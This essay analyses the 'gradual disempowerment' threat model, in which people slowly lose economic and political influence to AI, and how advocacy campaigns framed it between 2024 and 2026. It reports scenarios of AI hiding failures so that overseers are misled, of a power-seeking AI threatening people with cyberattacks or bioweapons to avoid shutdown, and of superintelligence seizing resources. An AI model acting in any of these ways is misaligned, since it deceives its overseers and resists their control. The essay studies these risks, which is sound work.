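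For a time, people would notice when a measure misled them and replace it with a better one. Eventually the whole system would become too complicated for people to reason about, and they would have to rely on AI to make the repairs, which would again need something to measure.

Two of Christiano's examples show how AI could weaken fire-alarm oversight. AI used to reduce complaints about the police might end up suppressing them or hiding police failures. AI that helps write laws might learn to make legislators appear to be solving problems while making the remaining problems harder to see. Lawmakers who waited for complaints would then hear fewer of them as the situation got worse.

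He thought there would be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while. Many would have a vague sense that something was off, and large populist movements might demand reform, but he thought they would mostly aim at the wrong targets.

Christiano was describing what happens if researchers fail at intent alignment, which means building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control even if every AI system did as its operator asked. Some advocacy groups have since taken up this idea.

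### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues set out their argument in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems serve people's interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They act deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and they also supply the work and thought that the systems cannot run without.
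3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, such as addictive media. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse. A company can turn economic power into favorable laws, and the laws into more economic power.
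6. If enough systems drift at once, people become disempowered, or "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes." In the worst case they could not even secure what they need to survive.

The second claim contains the central idea. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, whether or not they care about the customer. The customer has money to spend mainly because someone pays them to work. Cultures have had a similar safeguard, since ideologies that destroyed the communities holding them tended to disappear too. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces.

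Kulveit and colleagues think this safeguard is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. Their third claim is hard to test for the same reason. They can cite places where governments or companies needed people less, but none where those institutions hardly needed people at all.

The sixth claim also requires the loss of influence to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes depending on AI from being disempowered by it. People depend on electricity grids that few of them understand, but they can still vote to change how the grids operate. On this account, surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

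### Paid more and needed less

In the milder form of this loss, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people would stay prosperous, perhaps more so than today, but control a shrinking part of the economy. They compare this with many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures have little influence over the countries around them. In the more extreme form, absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

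An example shows how relative disempowerment could go unnoticed. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60% of the income, about the US share that Kulveit and colleagues cite. Over 30 years, output triples to 300, the workers' share falls to 30%, and the population stays the same. Workers' total income rises from 60 to 90, so the average worker is 50% better off. But their share of income has halved, and companies have correspondingly less reason to produce what they want.

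In the table, output still grows at a steady rate and the workers' share still falls by one percentage point a year.

| Year | Output | Workers' share | Workers' income | All other income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 10 | 144 | 50% | 72 | 72 |
| 20 | 208 | 40% | 83 | 125 |
| 30 | 300 | 30% | 90 | 210 |
| 40 | 433 | 20% | 87 | 346 |
| 50 | 624 | 10% | 62 | 562 |
| 60 | 900 | 0% | 0 | 900 |

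Workers' income rises as long as output grows faster, in percentage terms, than their share shrinks. Losing one percentage point reduces a 60% share by less than 2%, but a 20% share by 5%. Here income starts falling in year 34, when the workers' share is already down to 26%. Real trends would be less regular, but Kulveit and colleagues include a similar curve, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

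For more than three decades, the average worker in this economy would have no obvious reason to complain. Some workers would do much worse than average and would certainly complain, but the country's statistics would show rising pay.

The example doesn't show who receives the income that doesn't go to workers. At first, most of it would go to other people, including shareholders, landlords and savers with pensions. A falling labor share therefore first shifts power from some people to others, which is a familiar political problem. It disempowers humanity as a whole only if the owners also lose control. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen because AI systems would make decisions too quickly, and in too much detail, for owners to supervise. Christiano likewise imagined investors whose shares keep gaining value, surrounded by AI advisers who only make them believe they are having an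 effect.

### The case of the missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the nonprofit RAISE US published an estimate of what may be an early part of this process. (RAISE US has no connection to New York's RAISE Act.) Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers said of the missing workers, "They're not being hired in the first place."

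These figures imply that about 800,000 of the missing jobs were ones that the earlier trend predicted but that were never created, so nobody lost them.

The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates rose and companies had hired unusually many people during the pandemic. The best hint that AI played a part comes from job advertisements. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements that were for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. But that average includes the hiring boom, and the industries that adopted AI may also be the ones that overhired.

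The case does poorly on most of the five conditions for a working alarm. Researchers noticed the harm, but only by comparing employment with a trend line. A graduate whose applications go unanswered can't tell whether an employer chose software, hired someone else or had no vacancy. Officials who watch the unemployment rate may miss the problem too, because people who would have taken office jobs can find other work.

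Identifying a cause is even harder. If AI accounted for the entire gap, it would still be the result of separate decisions by thousands of employers, many of whom only left a post unfilled.

The missing workers, like the unemployed in Olson's account, have no organization of their own. RAISE US can speak about them, but it is led by Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*, two dozen major companies and philanthropies support its work to help workers train and change jobs. Companies that hire fewer beginners may well prefer a campaign for training to one for limits on automation. Nothing suggests that such a preference affected the estimate, but it could affect which remedies the group supports.

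Skeptics can check the employment figures, but the trend line is a matter of judgment. Lowering its assumed annual growth in white-collar employment after 2019 by about two-thirds of a percentage point would eliminate the gap.

Finally, no official is responsible for jobs that employers never advertised. As a remedy, Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, has proposed that the government use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. A single agency could not adopt such a large public spending program in response to a complaint.

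### Will people still have work?

The most familiar objection to the third claim is that people displaced by machines have always found other work, and the 4.4 million jobs added elsewhere also support it. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey, estimate that the US economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. They expect much of the growth to be in healthcare, construction and management. About 11 million workers may have to change occupations, and only about one worker in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Many customers may also keep preferring a human nurse or teacher, even if AI can do the work.

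Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sum to do. If AI can learn the more complex tasks too, people will have fewer kinds of work to move into. They add that workers and companies may stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would weaken human workers before AI could fully do their jobs. For example, a profession that stops hiring beginners will have fewer experts ten years later.

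Another decade of job growth wouldn't settle the dispute, because it would fit both McKinsey's forecast and the early years in the table. The number of jobs is also a poor measure of influence, which depends more on what would happen if the people in those jobs stopped working. The most promising version of the objection is that nurses will keep some power, however much of the economy AI runs, if hospitals still can't operate without them.

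### What governments need from citizens

Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways governments depend on their citizens, the first of which is tax revenue. A government funded by taxes on people's work has good reason to educate them and keep them productive. Autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, and Kulveit and colleagues consider this an important reason why both countries became democracies two generations later. If most tax revenue came from AI companies' profits, governments would lose much of this motive.

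Governments also need soldiers, police officers and spies. These people come from the population, and they can refuse to fire on it or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would reduce the number of people whose refusal matters. These systems could also help a government find and stop unrest before it spreads.

The third channel is the legal system. Legislators write laws, and officials and judges use discretion when they apply them to particular people. AI could draft the laws, interpret them and eventually decide cases. The law might then become so complicated that a citizen could not challenge a decision without help from another AI system.

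A government that lived on AI profits might behave in some ways like a rentier state, which is political scientists' term for a country that relies more on outside income, such as oil revenue, than on taxing its people. Citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. A government funded by AI could go further than an oil state, which still needs people to run its ministries and staff its army.

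Norway complicates the comparison because it was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Its case suggests that easy revenue doesn't have to undo an accountable government, though it may help an unaccountable one stay that way.

If a majority of voters disliked what AI was doing to the country, they could also elect a government to restrict AI. The right to vote doesn't depend on having a job, and politicians work hard to please retired people, who do little paid work.

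Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to have less effect on how a country is governed. Politicians would rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, to draft those laws, and even to explain existing law. Voters would also get much of their news and analysis from AI. A country that limited AI might fall further and further behind its rivals economically and militarily.

Retired people are a weaker counterexample than they appear, because they live in countries that still need their children's work. But this reply shows only that voters would be under pressure, and they might not give in. Societies have held back tempting technologies before, such as human cloning (Grace's example), though AI would be harder to hold back because it offers so many people an immediate advantage.

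### Redistribution and shifted burdens

A government could respond to a falling labor share by taxing the profits from AI and paying everyone an income. In the example economy, a 43% tax on all non-labor income in year 30 would raise 90 units. Paying that money to workers would bring their total to 180, which would restore their 60% share and be three times their starting income.

But half of their income would depend on a decision by the government. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". When governments depend on taxes from work, they need their citizens to be productive and cooperative. With large payments, citizens would need the government more, and it would have fewer reasons of its own to look after them.

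Giving people shares in AI companies would make them less dependent on annual budgets. But Kulveit and colleagues warn against relying on ownership alone, noting that English landowners lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting from a strong position. Sperling prefers jobs to cash payments, partly because a tight job market lets workers demand better terms. People in publicly funded care jobs could also strike, unlike people living on cash payments, though the government would still control the funding for their jobs. Redistribution could prevent absolute disempowerment as long as governments kept paying, but it would do much less to restore people's bargaining power.

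Using one institution to correct another creates similar problems in other areas. A government could protect people from manipulative AI content, but that would give it more control over what they read and believe. Giving voters more direct power over the government would leave it more exposed to anyone who used AI to shape public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues give two more reasons to doubt that institutions will correct one another. First, influence can work against the public as easily as for it. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to sway lawmakers and public opinion. Second, the incentives to adopt AI affect companies, governments and individuals at the same time, so no institution stays unaffected and able to correct the others. The tobacco example also gives some grounds for hope, because medical evidence, lawsuits and legislation eventually reduced smoking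 in many countries, though slowly and after many deaths.

### Advisers that do as they are told

In the discussion below Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a society with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo problems such as social media that manipulates people for clicks. He argued that a society that could no longer do this would go on to lose almost all control. He therefore expected people to either keep control or lose almost all of it, and thought a long period of partial control would be unstable.

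Christiano agreed with some of this. He thought people would most likely solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also conceded that the period in which people were losing control but could still act might look brief to an outside observer, perhaps only a year or two. If so, disempowerment would be gradual only in a technical sense, and campaigners would have very little time to respond.

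Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. Suppose an honest AI adviser tells a chief executive that replacing the staff will help the company but weaken the society it depends on. The executive may believe the warning and still replace the staff, because competitors will do so anyway. If other executives do the same, each adviser has served its client well, but the result is one that no client wanted.

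Better advice could still help if it let people coordinate. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend AI delegates that represent people's interests, and tools for collective bargaining. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity keeps control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. The disagreement is partly about whether AI will become good at helping rivals reach binding agreements before competition makes agreeing too great a sacrifice. Neither side has much evidence on this.

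### Would people put up with it?

The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out society's reaction. In his view, they include only feedback that makes matters worse and omit the strikes, riots, new political parties and laws that could slow or reverse the process. They also treat people as onlookers, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The people AI displaces may be better at organizing, since many are skilled professionals.

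He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has stronger worker protections, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies, so both may adopt AI differently from the United States. He expects countries to diverge, with some restricting AI and others fighting over it. His "social singularity" is the point when reactions to AI's expected arrival become strong enough to change how companies develop it or governments control it.

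Jedlička adds that who the public blames for a layoff matters more than whether AI caused it. Voters might blame AI for the missing white-collar jobs long before economists agree on the cause. That would help a campaign meet the second condition for an alarm, but it could also lead people to demand the wrong remedy.

Kulveit and colleagues expect governments with AI-run security forces to contain resistance, and competition between states to punish countries that hold back. The historical evidence is mixed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking revolts were often short-lived. The factories stayed, but British workers later won unions and the vote, when employers and the army still needed them.

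His critique succeeds against a prediction of smooth, unopposed decline but is weaker against the possibility that people resist and lose. He also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. A revolt that late would face a government that needed its citizens much less.

### Acting before the harm is visible

Most ways of objecting involve withholding something that others need. Strikers withhold work, consumers withhold money, and soldiers can refuse to use force. If AI makes these things less necessary, each method becomes less effective, even as evidence that something is wrong grows.

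The example economy shows how people who wait for a clear grievance could wait until they have little left to bargain with. In year 10 workers still receive half of all income and could do great damage by striking, but their pay is up 20% and they have little reason to. Their pay first falls in year 34, when they receive about a quarter of all income. They don't become poorer than they were at the start until year 51, and by then their share is 9%. Labor's share is only a rough guide to bargaining power, since a few engineers who keep the power grid running could have more influence than millions of office workers.

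Some methods would last longer than others. A strike like the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 loses its force once employers can use AI instead. Citizens could keep the legal right to vote, but the officials they elect might control less. Protest depends partly on how far the authorities can go to stop it and partly on whether they care about public approval.

Anyone raising the alarm therefore has to persuade people early, when the evidence is weakest and prosperity seems to contradict the warning. Jedlička compares AI to fossil fuels, whose effect on the climate became clear only after economies relied on them. Restrictions also become harder to maintain as AI improves, because companies lose more by obeying them and so have more reason to evade them.

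A small disaster might supply the missing evidence, but Christiano pointed out that if people are good at catching minor failures early, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all." Routinely fixing AI's faults could prevent the events that would persuade people to act on the larger problem.

Nobody knows when it would be too late for people to recover their influence. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points for this as an open research question, so a campaigner who gives a specific deadline, such as five years, is guessing.

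### Measuring disempowerment

Officials or researchers who tracked people's influence over time could warn of a decline without waiting for someone to be harmed. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of this influence in the economy, culture and politics, most of which no official agency collects.

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labor's share of income alongside a new figure for AI's share. Governments already estimate labor's share, but outsourcing, trade and changes in profits also affect it, so a fall wouldn't prove that AI was the cause. National accounts divide income mainly between labor and capital, so statisticians would have to agree on what counts as AI's share. The researchers also want to know what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. These figures would come closer to measuring control, but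 companies have little reason to disclose them, and an executive who approves every AI recommendation could truthfully report that a person made each decision.

Existing labor statistics also have gaps. Monroe (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, maps the federal data relevant to AI's spread through workplaces. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns that standard data may not fully capture jobs created by new technologies. An indicator that captured disappearing occupations better than new ones would make the situation look worse than it was.

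The cultural measures include how much popular content AI produces, how common and close people's relationships with AI are, and how well AI systems can persuade people or influence their emotions. Researchers can test persuasion in experiments, but AI's share of popular content is harder to measure because so many people now write or edit with its help.

In politics, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how complex legislation is, how large a role AI plays in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how much democratic procedures still affect outcomes. Complexity is easy to measure but a poor indicator on its own, since laws were long and obscure before AI. AI's role in government would be more informative, and legislators could require agencies to report it. A useful report would show how often officials overruled an AI recommendation and whether they opened the file before deciding.

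*Who's in Charge?* (2026) measures a related effect on individuals by looking for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with AI systems. It focuses on deference that leaves people with a distorted view of reality or with value judgments that are not really their own. It doesn't count all deference to AI, since taking good advice is often sensible. These patterns became more common over time in conversations on which users had given feedback, but the cause is uncertain, and people who give feedback may differ from other users.

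*Who's in Charge?* distinguishes what that measure covers from the loss of influence over a whole economy or state, but suggests a link between the two. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even when the AI has distorted the human members' judgment. Important work would then gradually move to teams whose decisions reflected human values less well. Detecting this would require data on which teams were winning business, as well as individual conversations.

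*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about armed forces. Commanders might not notice small losses of control until they had given up their authority, and researchers still lack a formal definition they could use to look for such losses. The paper suggests following the same institutions over many years and using forecasting methods to detect a decline early.

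The leading AI companies mostly test for dangers other than gradual disempowerment. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists six catastrophic risks, including gradual loss of control, and notes that the companies' capability assessments typically cover three others: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. A company could not fully assess gradual loss of control by testing its own model, because the result depends on how many employers and governments use AI and how much they still need people. National statistics offices are better placed to collect that information, but legislators would first have to request it and fund the work.

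## How advocates took up slow loss of control, 2024 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute published a warning about gradual disempowerment on its website almost a year before Kulveit and colleagues published theirs. In *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, Eisenpress (2024) wrote that one path to extinction is "gradual, with no single dramatic moment." He expected companies to appoint AI managers because their rivals had, and political parties to let AI shape their platforms because parties that refused would lose elections.

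In this account, unlike in the later paper, the threat is an AI that seeks power. Eisenpress argued that an AI told to "increase sales" would come to do so because power helps with almost any goal. He compared its rise to those of Hitler and Putin, who gained office through democratic processes and then removed the checks on their power one by one. He warned that the AI might threaten people with cyberattacks or biological weapons if they tried to switch it off.

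Eisenpress's example of people handing control to algorithms was the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs briefly wiped a trillion dollars off the stock market. The software moved too fast for its supervisors, but the crash was sudden rather than gradual, and most prices recovered that day. He wanted people to prove that more powerful AI is safe and beneficial before creating it, a test that would apply only to new models.

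### Appeals that put extinction last or left it out

In September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and two partner organizations presented an appeal at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state or government. According to the organizers' announcement, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do and that people must never do with it. They listed dangers from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, and warned that AI systems were gaining autonomy to make decisions and that, within years, meaningful human control would become harder to exert.

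The appeal did not mention extinction. One of its organizers told a disappointed reader that the word would have kept most of the heads of state and organizations from signing. Early signatories had also advised that "losing meaningful human control" was more concrete for policymakers and the public. Another reader agreed, reasoning that extinction is what might happen after people lose control and that talking about it invites comparisons with science fiction.

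The organizers' examples of red lines include AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without permission or that nobody can shut down. None limits how much work an employer or government office may hand to AI, although the signatories had named mass unemployment as a danger. Such a limit seems hard to set, because a red line needs a point that someone crosses and no single unfilled job marks that point.

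A month later the Future of Life Institute went further than its 2023 pause letter. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it will be done safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in." The preamble lists concerns about the technology, beginning with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" and ending with "even potential human extinction." The institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* dates the statement's release to October 22. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time the newsletter came out, and a later count reached 71,390.

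The preamble to the Statement on Superintelligence listed disempowerment first, but people who publicized the statement mostly repeated its warning about extinction. The Daily Beast ran the headline *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. Stuart Russell, who signed, defended the proposed prohibition as a safety requirement for a technology that its developers think could cause extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* presented the statement as building on earlier ones, such as its own from 2023. Even the suggested social media post in the official sharing kit, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, mentions only "dangerous superintelligent AI." These few examples are not a survey of the coverage, but they suggest that a preamble has little influence on which danger people hear about.

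### The race to replace

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) gave slow loss of control its fullest treatment. It opens by describing a "race to replace" people, first as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions," then in most jobs and decision-making roles. This race would concentrate power in "unaccountable institutions and their machines." The declaration does not mention extinction.

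A coalition wrote the declaration over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders among its supporters. Many of these groups already had members, staff and regular meetings, unlike the thousands of individuals who signed the pause letter. The declaration therefore starts closer than any earlier AI letter to meeting the third condition for a working alarm, which is an organization that can keep going.

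Several of its 33 principles address gradual disempowerment fairly directly:

- humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions" to AI;
- decisions about AI's role in transforming work and civic life need democratic support;
- AI development must not irreversibly limit people's control over their future;
- AI should empower its users and not enfeeble them;
- deadlines for suing AI companies should allow for "harms emerging over time."

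The last of these would help people who suffer a slow harm, since they may discover it only after the legal deadline has passed. California's SB 53, by contrast, counts only damage from a single incident.

The coalition's members agree less closely than the list of names implies. According to the PDF version of the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, only the Future of Life Institute signed the preamble about the race to replace, while the other signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US labor federation, added its own statement that work is essential to human dignity. It asked for stronger collective bargaining and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. These measures would help people keep the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

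### Extinction first, or jobs first

ControlAI has not widened its message in this way. Its campaign page opens with experts' warning that AI "poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war" and goes straight on to a prohibition on superintelligence. The organization's Gabriel Alfour (2026) defends this choice in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*. He recalls that people advised the group to talk about "current issues" instead, and says the support it won from British lawmakers proved them wrong.

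Humans in Control, a US grassroots group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, starts with more familiar concerns. *Announcing Humans in Control* sets out three rules: AI should help people without replacing them, companies and governments should answer for the harm they do, and nobody should build AI that people can't control. Its long-term goal is an international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence without strong evidence that people could control it. The group's fundraising page puts children and families first.

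The group lists ways it might fail, including that people may care about today's harms without wanting to organize against loss of control. It plans to connect the two in its presentations, using job loss to introduce loss of control, much as Joseph Miller does at PauseAI UK. Transformer quotes Anton Leicht's worry that a movement built this way will eventually drop existential risk. It also quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who calls job loss and surveillance "symptoms" of an unaccountable group of executives and investors gathering enormous power. McCoy's view comes closer to treating people's loss of influence as a danger in itself.

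### Comparing the campaigns

The table compares each campaign's main text, including any preamble but not linked pages, supplements or quotations from supporters. The coding follows four rules.

1. The danger named first is the first specific harm, in reading order, that the writers themselves treat as real.
2. Slow loss of influence is "described" if they explain that people hand work or decisions to AI and lose influence or control as a result. It is "named" if they mention an outcome such as disempowerment or replacement without explaining how it comes about, and "absent" otherwise.
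3. The responsible party is whoever they say is causing the danger or must answer for it.
4. The remedy is the main action they ask of governments or developers.

| Text | Danger named first | Slow loss of influence | Held responsible | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenpress, February 2024 | Extinction | Described | Competitive pressure and power-seeking AI | Proof of safety before anyone creates more powerful AI |
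| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Engineered pandemics | Described, briefly | Providers of advanced AI | An international agreement on red lines |
| Superintelligence statement, Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Economic obsolescence and disempowerment | Named | Leading AI companies | A prohibition on superintelligence, with two conditions for lifting it |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | Replacement of people | Described | AI companies | 33 principles, including a prohibition on superintelligence |
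| ControlAI, campaign page | Extinction | Absent | Nobody; the cause is superintelligence itself | A prohibition on superintelligence |
| *Announcing Humans in Control*, August 2026 or later | Replacement of people | Named | Companies and governments | An international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control |

Five of the six texts include slow loss of control in some form, and three describe how it would happen. The proposed remedies have changed less than the descriptions of the danger. In four of the six, the main proposal is to limit AI more powerful than today's, and a fifth, the declaration, includes such a limit.

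Another reader could reasonably code some cells differently. The call for red lines, for example, is coded "described" based on two sentences. Order is also a crude measure of emphasis, because the superintelligence statement's preamble builds up to extinction, and readers may remember the end of a list better than its beginning.

### Evitable

David Krueger helped start the 2023 extinction statement and later co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, so he could credibly center a campaign on either danger. He joined the founding team of the UK's AI Safety Institute but left in early 2024. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he told Mattila that the job had kept him from speaking to the public and that the institute's safety tests gave false assurance. He has since founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to inform and organize the public and end the race to superintelligence.

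His campaign leads with the risk of extinction. In the launch post, *AI is not inevitable*, he warns of it in the first paragraph and holds AI companies responsible. Near the end he mentions "the other risks," which are total unemployment, extreme concentration of power, and the end of human culture and relationships as people know them. He proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

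Krueger puts extinction first partly because he believes it is more likely than not on the current path, and partly because it would make every other effort pointless. Answering a survey about how societies could become more resilient to AI, Krueger (2026) objected that its questions assumed people would still exist. The risk of extinction also justifies his drastic remedy better than lesser harms would. *On the Political Feasibility of Stopping AI* argues that getting rid of advanced chips would clearly be worth it to avoid even a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. Few people would accept that step to avoid a 10% chance of lower wages.

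Krueger leads with extinction, which he wrote in the survey response could come quickly, through an AI that goes rogue, or gradually, as in the paper he co-wrote. In his view, the gradual route could end with "a bunch of successful companies but no humans alive anymore." He summed up the competitive pressure behind it as "adopt or die," and told Mattila that shareholders might even sue a company for letting people make its decisions.

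Mattila, who doubts that AI will end the world, found this hard to picture and asked how AI could take charge of a remote African village. Robots that build more robots made more sense to him. When he asked why people couldn't switch the robots off, Krueger returned to the slow scenario, in which fifty companies might each run part of the process and nobody would see the whole. Mattila is only one reader, but he listened to Krueger through two long interviews, and most of Krueger's audience will spend far less time on the argument.

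Evitable's core message is "AI is not inevitable, it is a political choice," which mentions neither danger. It suits gradual disempowerment rather well, since in that process employers and governments adopt AI partly because they expect everyone else to. Krueger keeps the more detailed analysis for specialists, in pieces such as *Ten different ways of thinking about Gradual Disempowerment*. Even there, one reader preferred to call many of the same troubles "human safety problems" and pointed out that the two names suggest very different solutions.

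### If anyone builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI keep sudden extinction at the center of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and base their case on how companies make AI. Engineers train a modern AI on enormous amounts of data instead of writing its goals into it, and they barely understand how the resulting system works. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence made this way to want strange things that nobody intended and to use the planet's resources to get them, and people would die because they were in the way.

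Yudkowsky and Soares also think humanity would get no second chance. In their view, researchers can learn from their mistakes while AI is too weak to kill everyone, but the methods they develop then have to work the first time on an AI that is strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare predicting the outcome to predicting that a beginner will lose to a chess program, where there is little doubt about the result even though nobody can foresee the moves.

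MIRI also expects this danger soon. *The Problem*, its summary of the case, quotes an interview in which Dario Amodei said AI could reach Anthropic's ASL-4 safety level between 2025 and 2028. Anthropic associates that level with AI that can gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the timing, superintelligence would arrive before a slow loss of influence had gone very far.

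Krueger shares much of this worry, but thinks the underlying problem is "more likely to be social than technical." Companies might deliberately build AI that pursues profit ruthlessly because it sells. A reliable way to give AI the goals its makers intended would remove most of the danger the book describes, but it would not stop competition from pushing people out of decision-making.

### Would a halt prevent gradual disempowerment?

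Many of these advocates warn that AI is replacing people, then call for a ban on AI that is much more powerful than today's. In *Stand with humanity*, the Future of Life Institute tells visitors that companies want to sell their employers "AIs that can replace you," and that they can help by stopping superhuman AI. Krueger likewise proposes an international ban on more powerful AI as the main protection against extinction, whether quick or gradual.

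Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, makes the best case for treating the two dangers as one. If AI agents are more capable than people and have different goals, people will lose to them in business, investment, politics and persuasion as well as in the job market. The agents' goals might win "in one crushing step, or win out in a trillion small familiar ways." Not building those agents would prevent both outcomes.

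Grace's argument depends on AI having goals of its own. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence to AI that follows instructions and need not be superintelligent. The Institute's statement defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks." A company could sell a system that does most office work as well as an average employee, at a tenth of the cost, but falls far short of that definition.

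A ban on all more powerful models would cover more. As an invented example, suppose current AI could do 30% of a country's office work but employers use it for only 3%, and that without a ban, better models would eventually do 90%. The ban would prevent two-thirds of the eventual automation. People would still do most of the work and could still bargain, so the ban would probably prevent the most extreme forms of disempowerment. But AI's share of the work could still grow tenfold, from 3% to 30%, without any new models, and better software built around the existing ones would raise the limit further. The ban would also give officials who had stopped reading case files because a current model summarized them no reason to start again.

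Krueger's proposal to remove advanced chips goes furthest, because companies need chips to run AI as well as to train it. It would also require the most government power to enforce. Mattila objects that such controls would give states extraordinary authority over information and private business, and that well-connected firms would benefit. If he is right, the proposal would itself take some influence away from ordinary people.

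One of the Institute's conditions for ending a halt is scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe and controllable, but people could still lose influence as companies put it to work. The other condition, public buy-in, is a better safeguard because it gives the public a veto. But people might well consent while their incomes were rising, and in the example economy incomes rise for more than 30 years.

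*What Happens After We Stop AI* asks how long a halt should last and what people should do with the time, but argues that they don't need the answers before trying to stop AI. That is reasonable if the danger begins with the next model, but less so if it continues during the halt as employers and government agencies find more uses for the models they already have.

The gradual disempowerment researchers asked for more than a halt. In *Position*, the conference version of their paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call for governance that specifically addresses the "incremental erosion of human influence." Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knew of no good solution. Some partial measures, such as the longer deadlines for lawsuits in the declaration and the bargaining rights that the AFL-CIO's institute requested, would at least apply to AI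 already in use. Legislators could adopt either without waiting for an international agreement to stop AI.

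## Experiments on which warnings move people, 2025 and 2026

Most Americans already share some of the worries that these campaigns put first. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control; about as many said so about protecting workers, but only about half said so about promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

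Concern had not clearly grown during the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) put it at 71% in early May. The pollsters offered different answer choices, so a gap of this size is weak evidence of a trend.

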